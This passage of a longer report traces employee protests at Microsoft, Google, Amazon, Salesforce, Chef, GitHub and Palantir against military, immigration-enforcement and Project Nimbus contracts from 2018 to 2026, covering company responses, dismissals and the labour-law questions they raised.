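Nadella refused within days. He told CNN that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom. The employees had a stronger case than in October 2018, because they gave a count of signers and objected to a specific product whose makers felt misled, but they got no concession. Fortune (2019) reported in October that executives intended to keep supplying the military. In March 2021 the Army ordered the headsets in a deal worth up to almost $22 billion. Microsoft gave up the programme only in 2025, when the defence company Anduril took it over after years of technical problems.

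The lag was about three months. No rival had just refused similar work, and Google had left JEDI more than four months earlier, so rivals' actions do little to explain the timing.

### The award, the cancellation and Google's return

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on October 25, 2019, after narrowing the field to Microsoft and Amazon. The award notice, reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *department of defense contracts valued at $7 million and above* (2019), described the work as cloud services for "business and mission operations" but gave employees almost no information about how the military would use the system.

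Amazon challenged the award in court that November, arguing that President Trump's hostility to Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, had influenced the choice. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Suit Saying Trump Cost It $10 Billion Bid Kept Alive* (2021) reported that on April 28, 2021, a judge refused to dismiss those claims. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on July 6 that year.

The Department of Defense's official explanation for cancelling the contract, in *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, was that its needs and the technology had changed since 2018. Microsoft (2021) blamed the litigation, which it expected to last at least another year. *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave weight to both explanations, noting that the April ruling threatened further delay and that military agencies had come to prefer using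 several clouds. None of these explanations involves employees, and the Microsoft employees' letter very probably played no part.

The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which the Pentagon would divide among several companies. The Pentagon initially thought only Microsoft and Amazon could do the work, but Google wanted to join them. At a company meeting in 2021, more than 1,000 Google employees backed a question about how JWCC differed from JEDI, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, replied that Google would be "proud to work with the DoD". In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the $9 billion contract, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported. The Navy has since placed orders with all four.

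Google's return suggests that practical obstacles mattered more in 2018 than its statement implied. Its AI Principles were no looser in 2022 and still banned weapons work, but the Pentagon now considered Google capable of the contract work and no longer wanted one company to do all of it. A defender of Google could answer that a shared contract lets a supplier decline particular orders, which would make it easier to respect the principles. If the employees did win a victory over JEDI, it lasted about four years.

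## Contracts with US immigration enforcement, 2018 to 2026

Google and Microsoft employees protested against military work soon after they learned of a contract or a bid. Protests over immigration enforcement have mostly started instead when a customer that employees already knew about did something that shocked them. The customers were two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border. Staff at their suppliers organised between 2018 and 2020 and again from January 2026.

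### Microsoft and the family separations

In January 2018 Microsoft published a blog post that presented its work for ICE as a success for Azure, its cloud service, and suggested that ICE could use Azure to speed up facial recognition. The contract was worth $19.4 million. There is no record of a collective protest against it in the next five months.

That spring the Trump administration began prosecuting everyone who crossed the border without authorisation, and by mid-June officials had separated about 2,000 children from the parents they prosecuted. On June 18, the January post resurfaced on social media (GeekWire, 2018). Microsoft replied the same day that it was "dismayed" by the separations and was not helping federal agencies carry them out.

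About a dozen employees thought this reply was inadequate and wrote an open letter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, which they posted on an internal message board. More than 100 colleagues signed it within hours, according to *Microsoft Employees Protest Work With ICE, as Tech Industry Mobilizes Over Immigration* (Frenkel, 2018). The signers wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, open its other government contracts to review, and refuse to work with anyone who violates international human rights law.

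That evening Nadella called the policy "cruel and abusive" in a memo to staff. He said the ICE contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management. Frenkel presented the memo as an effect of employee activism, and the letter may well have hurried it. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already criticised the separations on Sunday, and the heads of Apple, Google and Uber also spoke out on Tuesday. Microsoft also gave up little by condemning the policy. Nadella kept the contract, as Bach (2018) reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation*.

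On June 20, Trump signed an order to end the separations, but Microsoft employees continued their campaign. Jezebel's *Microsoft Workers Reportedly Confront CEO With Petition Demanding Termination of ICE Contract* reports that they presented Nadella with a petition during the question session at a July event for interns. It had more than 300,000 signatures, including 500 from Microsoft staff, about 0.4 percent of the workforce. Microsoft still did not cancel the contract.

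The separations explain why Microsoft employees acted that week in June much better than secrecy or the example of other firms does. The letter's signers objected to supplying an agency that was "actively enforcing this inhumane policy", and the policy did not yet exist in January, when Microsoft itself published news of its work for ICE on the Azure blog. Few employees may have read that post, so its rediscovery five months later probably mattered. No competitor had refused ICE's business. Google had announced its exit from Maven on June 1, however, and the Microsoft signers called themselves part of "a growing movement", so they may have taken encouragement from Google's staff.

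### Salesforce and Amazon

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and staff, announced in March 2018 that CBP would use its products. On June 25 more than 650 employees, about one in fifty, asked its chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider. Benioff kept the contract, saying that CBP was not using Salesforce to separate families. In July protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, as WBUR showed in *Tech Workers Demand CEOs Stop Doing Business With ICE, Other U.S. Agencies*. When Salesforce offered $250,000 to RAICES, a Texas charity that gives immigrants legal help, the charity refused it because of the CBP contract. Salesforce later created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use to set rules for its products, a procedural change that left the contract in place.

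Amazon employees made two complaints in a letter that became public the same week as Microsoft's. The first was that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its facial recognition service, to police forces, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had revealed in May. Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, quoted signers who said the disclosure troubled them. The second complaint was that Amazon's servers hosted Palantir, whose software ICE used. The employees demanded "a choice in what we build", according to The Register's *Amazon staffers protest firm's 'support of the surveillance state'* (2018).

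Amazon was still seeking immigration business in 2018. It met ICE that June at the offices of the consultancy McKinsey, according to documents obtained by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and described in Biometric Update's *ACLU seeks disclosure of facial recognition plans from Homeland Security*. The Daily Beast reported that Amazon had been pitching Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to the agency. By October, 450 employees had signed a protest letter and one had published an anonymous article explaining why, according to *450 Amazon employees protest facial recognition software being sold to police* (Carbone, 2018). Bezos had just said that big technology firms should keep working with the Pentagon. Amazon continued to host Palantir and has announced no change since.

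### The police moratorium of 2020

Amazon eventually placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on June 10, 2020, the day after IBM left the facial recognition business. On June 11, Smith said that Microsoft was not selling the technology to the police and would not until there was a national law, Michigan Public (2020) reported. Democrats in Congress were proposing limits on federal use of the technology, and Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules.

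Amazon never said why it paused police use of its facial recognition technology when it did. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) mentions employee pressure alongside the protests over George Floyd's death, IBM's exit from facial recognition, and research led by Joy Buolamwini at MIT that found the technology performed worse on some races and on women. Amazon had attacked her methods in 2019. A group of AI researchers had defended her and called on the company to stop selling the technology to police.

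Amazon also had little revenue to lose. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, searched public records and found only two US agencies that had used or tested Rekognition, a sheriff's office in Oregon and the Orlando police, who decided not to adopt it. Most police facial recognition came from less well-known companies such as NEC and Idemia. Amazon could easily give up such a small business, so the moratorium is weak evidence of the employees' power.

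Amazon gave neither a reason nor an end date when it extended the moratorium in 2021, according to the Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. The moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in May 2026. It bars police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. But a separate clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations, and gives an FBI statement as a model for how they should disclose that use. Amazon therefore seems to allow federal agencies to use the feature, and the moratorium may not cover ICE.

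### Chef and GitHub, 2019

Chef, a Seattle company whose software configures large numbers of servers, is the clearest case of a supplier giving up immigration work. In September 2019 news spread that it had a contract with ICE worth about $95,000. Seth Vargo, a former employee, then deleted code he had written and published for free, which many Chef customers relied on. Some customers' systems stopped working until Chef restored the code several hours later.

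Barry Crist, the chief executive, at first defended the contract and said that Chef should not pick and choose among government projects. Within days he announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and CBP when they expired over the following year, and would donate the equivalent of that year's revenue from them to charities that helped separated families. Crist credited introspection and discussion inside the company, so staff opinion probably played some part. But he changed course only after an outsider had broken Chef's customers' systems and the technology press had covered the company widely.

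A few weeks later GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, faced a similar demand. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, told staff in an email that GitHub had renewed an ICE licence worth roughly $200,000, and employees protested on October 9. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reports that Microsoft staff began circulating a letter of support, whose writers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They wrote that the contract made everyone at the parent company "complicit".

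Friedman argued that GitHub did not know what ICE was doing with GitHub Enterprise Server, which the agency ran on its own machines. ICE might use it for projects that GitHub's managers would support as well as ones they would oppose. He promised $500,000 to nonprofits that help immigrants, two and a half times the value of the licence, so revenue from ICE can't have been his reason for keeping it. Several employees resigned over the next few weeks, but GitHub did not cancel the licence.

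The GitHub protest started sixteen days after Chef's announcement. Chef sells to the same programmers as GitHub, though it is not a direct competitor. Its decision had just shown that a software company could stop working with ICE, which may have made GitHub's staff more willing to object. The renewal and Friedman's defence of it gave them a more immediate reason.

### Google's petition and the dismissals

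CBP had meanwhile invited bids to provide it with cloud services. On August 14, 2019, a group called Googlers for Human Rights published a petition asking Google to promise not to bid and not to work for ICE or the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after migrant children who arrive alone. Fortune (2019) counted 70 signatures at the launch. The number passed 700 within a week, according to WSVN's *Google employees call for pledge not to work with ICE*, and eventually reached about 1,500. Bids had been due on August 1, so the petition, like the JEDI letter, came too late for its main request. The petitioners could still have asked Google to withdraw a bid, but the company would not say whether it had made one.

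Google never made the promise, and in October the press reported that CBP was testing Anthos, a Google cloud product. A year later The Intercept reported that the agency had bought Google's AI services through a reseller, which would have made the purchase hard for employees to see.

On November 25, 2019, Google dismissed Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, who had been active in protests at the company, including the one over CBP. Google accused them of repeatedly breaking its data security rules by searching for and sharing internal documents outside their jobs. They replied that the documents were open to any employee and that Google was punishing them for organising. In December, Google dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. She had written a browser notice that reminded colleagues of their right to organise when they visited the website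 of a consultancy Google had hired, which was known for helping employers resist unions.

US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It is less clear whether it protects protests over the employer's choice of customers. The National Labor Relations Board's first complaint against Google, in December 2020, covered only Berland and Spiers. In 2021 the board's acting general counsel revived the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman, and his view of their dismissals would have extended protection to the CBP campaign itself. But the workers and Google settled privately and the board never ruled, so employees who now organise against a customer have a respectable legal argument but no precedent from this case.

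### Minneapolis, January 2026

The second wave of protest was a response to two killings by federal immigration agents in Minneapolis, where the second Trump administration had sent thousands of them. An ICE agent shot and killed Renée Good, a US citizen, on January 7, 2026, and Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, on January 24. Technology workers started a joint letter after Good's death, and it spread faster after Pretti's, according to LeadDev (2026).

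The letter's organisers, ICEout.tech, asked chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave US cities, to cancel all company contracts with ICE, and to speak out against the agency's violence. TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* notes that the letter used the precedent of October 2025, when technology leaders had reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a planned deployment of federal forces to San Francisco. The signers were therefore relying at least as much on their employers' influence with the president as on their own influence with their employers.

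By January 26, 2026, more than 450 people at companies including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Salesforce had signed a letter urging chief executives to condemn ICE. Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026) reported that day that most chief executives were staying silent, whereas in 2018 many of them had condemned the family separations within days. Axios linked the silence to Silicon Valley's move to the right and its support for Trump's AI policies. The letter had over 1,700 signatures by February 6, but they were spread over so many companies that they put little pressure on any one of them.

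Google employees then wrote their own petition, asking the company to disclose its contracts with the immigration agencies and end them. It had more than 900 signatures on February 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026), and more than 1,300 about a week later, some from contractors, according to WBLS's *Google Workers Sign Letter Opposing Company's Partnership With ICE, DHS*. Fewer than 1% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees signed. The petitioners also asked for an emergency staff meeting, live and recorded, with no AI-generated summaries or filtering of questions (HCAMag, *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company's links to ICE*). Google declined to comment to Bloomberg Government, but it had previously said that some of its work for Homeland Security was basic cloud infrastructure available to many customers.

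Unlike the 2019 petitioners, these employees also raised their own safety, asking Google to recognise the violence that workers faced in cities where ICE and CBP were operating. Some were certainly afraid, especially those on visas, and the demand also strengthened their legal position because safety is a working condition. HR Brew's *Google employees signed a petition opposing the company's ties to ICE* (2026) advised personnel managers on what the law requires when staff sign such a petition.

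Google has announced no change to its immigration contracts. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, began a campaign there over the contracts that later turned to Google's Pentagon work. In February 2026, Salesforce employees circulated a letter asking Benioff to denounce ICE after he joked at a company event that its agents were watching foreign staff. Salesforce had offered ICE its AI tools the year before to help recruit agents. Microsoft's relationship with ICE has grown since employees opposed it in 2018. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that ICE had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in six months.

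One supplier, the French technology services company Capgemini, said on February 1 that it would sell the American subsidiary that worked for ICE. French ministers had demanded an explanation, and unions at the company had objected. The unions' influence is difficult to separate from the ministers', but employees in the United States had no comparable political support.

### Palantir

Palantir was the most exposed company. It had built ICE's case management system, and in April 2025 it won $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, which tracks people the agency may deport. Bloomberg and others had covered this work, and some staff were already uneasy. In December 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that employees were discussing whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE used the software for extrajudicial actions or in breach of the company's civil liberties principles. During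 the first wave of protest, more than 200 employees had signed a letter about ICE to the chief executive, Alex Karp, and Palantir renewed the contract in 2019.

After Pretti's death, Palantir employees objected to the company's work with ICE in a company-wide Slack channel. Futurism, summarising a WIRED investigation, quoted one who thought "ICE are the bad guys", asked whether the contract was worth the damage to Palantir's reputation, and wondered if a Democratic administration would cancel the company's contracts in revenge. Critical posts drew dozens of approving reactions. Several employees said they had been learning about the company's work from the news, including its tool for finding people to deport, which used Medicaid records. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes outside criticism of the same tool.

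Managers answered the questions but did not change the work. On an updated internal page, Palantir's civil liberties team acknowledged reports of racial profiling and the risk to the company's reputation, and argued that the software helped ICE act more precisely. When staff asked if ICE could use the software for purposes outside the contract, an executive replied that Palantir did not police every use of its platform and that there would always be "bad apples". In a letter of March 6, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation published, Palantir (2026) argued that human rights often conflict and that it is not always clear which choice best protects them.

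In February, weeks after the Slack protest, Homeland Security gave Palantir a larger deal, a five-year purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion that lets the department's agencies buy its software without a new competition each time (SiliconANGLE, *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics*, 2026). In April, staff told WIRED that managers now responded to criticism with "philosophical soliloquies and redirection" (Nusca, *Palantir staff reportedly question company's commitment to civil liberties*, 2026).

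### Why so few companies gave way

| Company and work | Value | Known staff protest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ICE cloud services | $19.4 million | 500 signatures, 2018 | No change |
| Salesforce, CBP software | Undisclosed | More than 650 signatures, 2018 | Procedural change |
| Amazon, hosting Palantir | Undisclosed | 450 signatures, 2018 | No change |
| Amazon, police facial recognition | Very few customers | The same 450 signatures | Partial change in 2020, mostly for other reasons |
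| Chef, ICE software | About $95,000 | Internal discussion, plus a former employee's sabotage, 2019 | Reversal, at expiry |
| GitHub, ICE licence | About $200,000 | Staff letter and resignations, 2019 | No change |
| Google, CBP and ICE work | Undisclosed | About 1,500 signatures in 2019, more than 1,300 in 2026 | No change |
| Palantir, ICE and Homeland Security | Up to $1 billion over five years | Slack protest, 2026 | No change, then a larger deal |

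Contract value does not distinguish the companies that gave in to employee protest from those that did not. Chef, which gave in, and GitHub, which did not, had ICE contracts of similar size, and GitHub could have afforded the loss far more easily. Microsoft's $19.4 million contract was worth less than 0.02 percent of its annual revenue.

The business each company risked losing from other government customers explains more. When GitHub's staff protested, Microsoft was competing for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, which it won sixteen days later, and for a large contract to supply military email. Dropping ICE would have shown the Pentagon that Microsoft's employees could veto a customer. Amazon and Google also wanted more federal work. Chef had much less federal business at stake and depended heavily on the goodwill of programmers, some of whom wrote its code for free.

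Palantir's finances support the same conclusion. The *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the company, puts ICE's awards to Palantir since 2011 at more than $287 million, or roughly $19 million a year. Palantir's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 alone was $1.4 billion, according to Shore Africa's *Black billionaire Alex Karp's Palantir secures $1 billion DHS deal* (2026). Even if Homeland Security spends the full $1 billion evenly over five years, that would be less than 4 percent of Palantir's revenue at the late-2025 rate. But Palantir sells to many other parts of the US government, and its chief technology officer told staff that the new agreement could lead to wider use in other agencies, so losing the government's trust would cost it far more than losing ICE's business.

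A supplier's power to switch off a service has mattered less than Vargo's example might suggest. Vargo could break Chef's software because it depended on code he controlled, but Chef restored it within hours. GitHub could not switch off software on ICE's own machines. It could have let the licence lapse, but ICE could have found another way to store code. Amazon could block police from using its facial recognition service, but they could buy from its competitors. ICE itself uses Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the public internet, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project documents in *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Palantir would be much harder to replace because ICE has relied on its case management software for more than a decade. Palantir's engineers could disrupt deportations more than any other group of technology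 workers by refusing to maintain that software, but none has publicly proposed this.

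## Project Nimbus at Google and Amazon, 2021 to 2026

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's programme for moving its data and software onto commercial cloud services. On April 21, 2021, the government chose Google and Amazon Web Services for the work, worth about $1.2 billion (Orbach, 2021, *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners of Israel's $1.2 billion milestone cloud*). They beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Google and Amazon accepted terms meant to stop them from leaving under pressure, whereas most suppliers of the US immigration agencies could have let their contracts lapse and chose not to.

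The Israeli government was open about the military's part in the project. In *Nimbus Tender*, Israel's Government Procurement Administration lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among its partners. On May 24 the government announced that it had signed the deal, which covered the public sector and the military (Teitelbaum, 2021, *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs*). NoCamels dates the signing a few days earlier.

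Google expected to earn more from Nimbus than its share of the $1.2 billion. In January 2021 its staff estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, because private customers such as the drug maker Teva would use it too. The estimate comes from an internal report that The Intercept described in *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

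### Clauses against a boycott

The main restriction on the companies is that they cannot shut down their services. When reporters asked in May 2021 whether they could, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer in the Israeli Finance Ministry's legal department, said officials had considered this when they wrote the tender and that under its terms "the answer is no", Data Center Dynamics reported. The companies also may not deny service to particular government bodies, so they could not, for example, stop serving the army while still serving the health ministry.

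In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation based on leaked ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. Under the contract, Israel may use any service it likes unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology. Google and Amazon may not restrict that use, even if it violates their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they do, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had worried that a foreign court might force the companies to cut off service, or that the companies might do so themselves under pressure from employees or shareholders. The officials were therefore guarding against the kind of campaign that had worked against Maven, whether or not they had Maven in mind.

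Another clause requires the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data and bars them from disclosing the order. They would do this by paying Israel a sum that corresponds to the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations, but would not say whether they had ever sent such a warning.

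According to a New York Times article that Deccan Herald carried, however, Israel refused to write Google's AI Principles into the contract but said that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service. That right, if it exists, is probably narrow. The terms that apply to Nimbus are an "adjusted" version, which the Finance Ministry keeps confidential. A second internal Google report, written after the company won the contract, advised that any conflict between its terms and Israel's requirements would be settled in the customer's favour. Google might be able to suspend an agency for spreading computer viruses, but it is much less likely that it could suspend the army for how it fights.

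In 2018 Google could leave military work without breaking a contract. It let the Maven contract lapse after 18 months and left the JEDI competition before bidding. Nimbus runs for seven years at first, and Israel can extend it to as many as 23, with what the second internal report called "limited ability for Google to walk away". Waiting for the contract to expire could therefore take until the 2040s. Google could afford to break the contract and pay the penalties, but no outsider has published their size, and a breach would alarm other governments that buy its cloud services. Employees who opposed Nimbus were asking for a much larger concession than the Maven signers had won.

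Google's managers were warned about the contract before they bid. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an email of December 10, 2020, in which Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, told executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which Israel could change on its own. A report the next month predicted "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI from the Israeli military. Google could easily have refused that winter. There is no record of employees protesting then, when the tender was public but the warnings were not.

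### Small protests, 2021 to 2023

Employees objected to working for the Israeli military before they campaigned against Nimbus by name. In May 2021, during an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, a group of Jewish employees at Google wrote an internal letter asking Pichai to recognise the harm done to Palestinians and to consider ending any contracts with the IDF. The Forward's *Jewish employees urge Google to support Palestinians, reconsider contracts with Israeli entities* reported at least 250 signatures, though the signature line also mentioned "external supporters". Roughly 500 Amazon employees made a similar request to Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy, who then ran AWS, as Fox Business reported in *Employees ask Amazon to sever contracts with Israeli defense forces*. The Google letter circulated in the same weeks that the Israeli government signed the Nimbus contracts.

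The first known letter against Nimbus itself appeared in The Guardian on October 12, 2021. More than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers had signed it, according to The Times of Israel's *Anonymous Google, Amazon workers decry deal with Israel*. They asked their employers to withdraw from the project and cut all ties with the IDF. The signers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, so nobody outside the group could check the count. Even if the count is accurate, the Maven letter had more than forty times as many signatures from Google workers.

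That month two advocacy groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, joined the workers in starting No Tech for Apartheid. The campaign copied the method of No Tech for ICE, an earlier effort by the Latino organisation Mijente. Outside members allowed it to demonstrate at company conferences and offices, as it did in 2022, without asking many employees to show their faces. But they also made it easier for Google to dismiss the protests as the work of outsiders.

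In July 2022, The Intercept obtained training materials that showed Google offering Israeli ministries, including the Ministry of Defense, its full set of cloud AI tools. These included face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which is meant to infer attitudes from text, speech or faces. The disclosure gave the campaign better evidence of what Israel had bought, but it did not lead to mass protest at either company.

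Ariel Koren, a marketing manager at Google and one of the campaign's best-known members, had organised openly against Nimbus. Google told her to move to São Paulo within 17 days or lose her job. She called this retaliation, but the National Labor Relations Board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence, and she resigned in August 2022.

### The sit-ins and the dismissals

Protest grew after October 7, 2023, when a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel and Israel began its war in Gaza. On December 14, hundreds of people gathered outside Google's San Francisco offices, according to an Associated Press caption reprinted in Globeistan's *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. Few of them worked at Google, so the size of the crowd is poor evidence of opinion inside the company. Google told KQED that the people organising against Nimbus "largely don't work at Google", and KQED's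 reporting from the protest supports this, though it found a few employees, including Valerie Kuan, a software engineer.

In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a company speaker at a conference in New York, shouting that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". Google dismissed him. By then more than 200 employees had joined a protest group inside the company.

On April 16, 2024, dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They broadcast the protest live until police removed them. Police arrested nine people for trespassing, and Google dismissed 28 that week, Fortune (2024) reported. Within days the number dismissed had reached about 50, by the organisers' count. No Tech for Apartheid said Google had dismissed people who took no direct part,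 which Google denied.

Google had not treated protesting employees this harshly before. It had dismissed five in 2019, and nobody is known to have lost a job for signing the Maven letter in 2018. Fortune connected the dismissals to the end of a long boom in which technology workers could bring their personal beliefs to work. Google could now replace fifty people more easily, and it probably judged that keeping them would encourage more sit-ins.

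The campaign also tried to make recruiting harder. In June 2024 it announced that more than 1,100 science and engineering students and young workers had pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the companies left Nimbus. There is no sign that either company had trouble filling jobs as a result.

### The Google DeepMind letter

Google's AI researchers were harder to replace than most of its staff. About 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter dated May 16, 2024, asking its leaders to end the lab's involvement with military organisations. Time magazine made the letter public in August.

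The signers cited reporting on Nimbus but wrote that they were not objecting to any particular conflict. They wanted DeepMind to investigate claims that armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to its technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They could appeal to a commitment against military use that DeepMind's founders had obtained when Google bought the company in 2014.

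The signers were asking for less than No Tech for Apartheid, since Google could in principle have kept Nimbus and withheld DeepMind's models. But the contract gives Israel access to any service in the supplier's catalogue, and Google sells those models through its cloud, so meeting even this narrower demand would probably have put Google in breach. Signers who spoke to Time said they had received no meaningful response by August.

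### What Google said about military use

Google's public response barely changed in these years. A spokesperson repeatedly said that Nimbus served government ministries that had agreed to Google's terms, and that the contract was not aimed at classified work or "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees the same assurance at a staff meeting on October 30, 2024. Pichai called Google "a partner to like-minded governments" in remarks that KQED quoted.

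Google's internal documents make that answer look misleading, even if parts of it are literally true. According to them, Nimbus would include unclassified work from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. A separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work, so Google could truthfully say that Nimbus was not for classified material. Google would not tell The Intercept whether it had any part in Natrolite. It also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would hold joint drills with the security agencies and receive information they could not share with the rest of the company.

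Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned arms maker, also uses Google's cloud through Nimbus. Rafael, another state-owned arms maker, announced in June 2023 that it had begun moving some unclassified work to AWS, according to The Intercept (2024). Abraham (2024) reported in *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* that Israeli military intelligence stored data in Amazon's cloud. A commander in the army's computing unit said the companies' services had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

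This is good evidence that the Israeli military used Google's and Amazon's services and found them useful, but it does not connect Nimbus to a particular strike or arrest. The best-known report of Google software identifying people in Gaza concerned face recognition in Google Photos, a consumer product that requires no government contract. Critics answer that Google agreed to terms that would keep it from finding out about links to particular strikes or arrests, so the lack of proof does little to clear the company.

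Amazon rarely commented. It told the journalists behind the 2025 investigation that it does not discuss its customers without their consent and does not "have visibility into their workloads".

### Does the law protect this kind of protest?

Most American employees work "at will", meaning that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment does not protect Google staff from being dismissed for protesting, because it restricts the government, not private companies. Their main protection is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers joint action for "mutual aid or protection".

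It is unclear whether a protest over what an employer sells, and to whom, counts as mutual aid under Section 7. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Section 7 covers some political causes beyond the workplace, but not those too remotely connected to employees' interests as employees. *NLRB v. Jefferson Standard* (1953) is worse for the Google workers. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute, and the Court let the station dismiss them. A leaflet asking Google to stop selling cloud services to Israel also criticises the company's business rather than its treatment of staff.

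The dismissed workers could reply that the work itself is a condition of employment. An engineer who has to maintain a system that an army uses, perhaps where her relatives live, has a stake in the contract that an ordinary critic of Google lacks. The board's acting general counsel took a similar view in the border agency case, which ended in a settlement.

Legal protection for the sit-ins also depends on the method of protest. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), employers have been able to dismiss workers who seize the workplace, even over a grievance that the law protects. The board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, but workers who occupy an executive's office until the police arrive have a hard case to win. Anyone Google dismissed who had not joined the occupation would have a stronger claim, but only if the Act protected the subject of the protest.

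Dismissed workers complained to the board at the end of April 2024, arguing that their protest concerned their working conditions. No ruling on the merits has become public, so American employees who protest about one of their employer's customers still can't know in advance whether the law protects them.

### From 2025 to December 2026

In spring 2025 Alphabet's board advised shareholders to reject a proposal for an independent audit of whether customers' use of its products for surveillance and military purposes contributed to human rights abuses. The proposal cited Nimbus. The board pointed to Google's existing oversight and to its AI Principles, from which Google had removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance that February.

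That September Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's access to its services, after journalists reported that the military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls there. Google and Amazon had given up the right to do this when they signed the Nimbus contract. They reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted such terms. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

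Protest inside Google continued on a smaller scale. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her team, which worked on beneficial uses of AI, asking how it could ignore Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put Nimbus on a team meeting's agenda, and when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" on internal channels, they were removed for breaking the company's language rules, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She resigned in October 2026 over Google's Israeli and American military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that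 clause against people who criticised it after leaving, a concession on speech that had no effect on Nimbus.

In mid-2026 EFF, the digital rights group, wrote that it had seen "no meaningful action by either company" more than a year and a half after it first raised its concerns. Google had promised several times to answer its questions, while Amazon had not replied. Neither company has dropped the contract or announced narrower terms.

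*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* attributes the protest's failure to a binding contract and to business interests. The contract would be enough to explain the failure, but it probably wasn't the only cause. Amazon kept hosting Palantir, and Google refused to rule out work for the US border agency, though no known clause required either decision. Google also accepted the Nimbus terms after its own lawyers and consultants had warned about them. With a few hundred employees objecting, Google would probably have kept the contract even if it had been free to leave. The clauses matter more as a limit on what a larger protest could have achieved, because they ruled out the concession Google made over Maven.

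### Signing, first letter and largest protest

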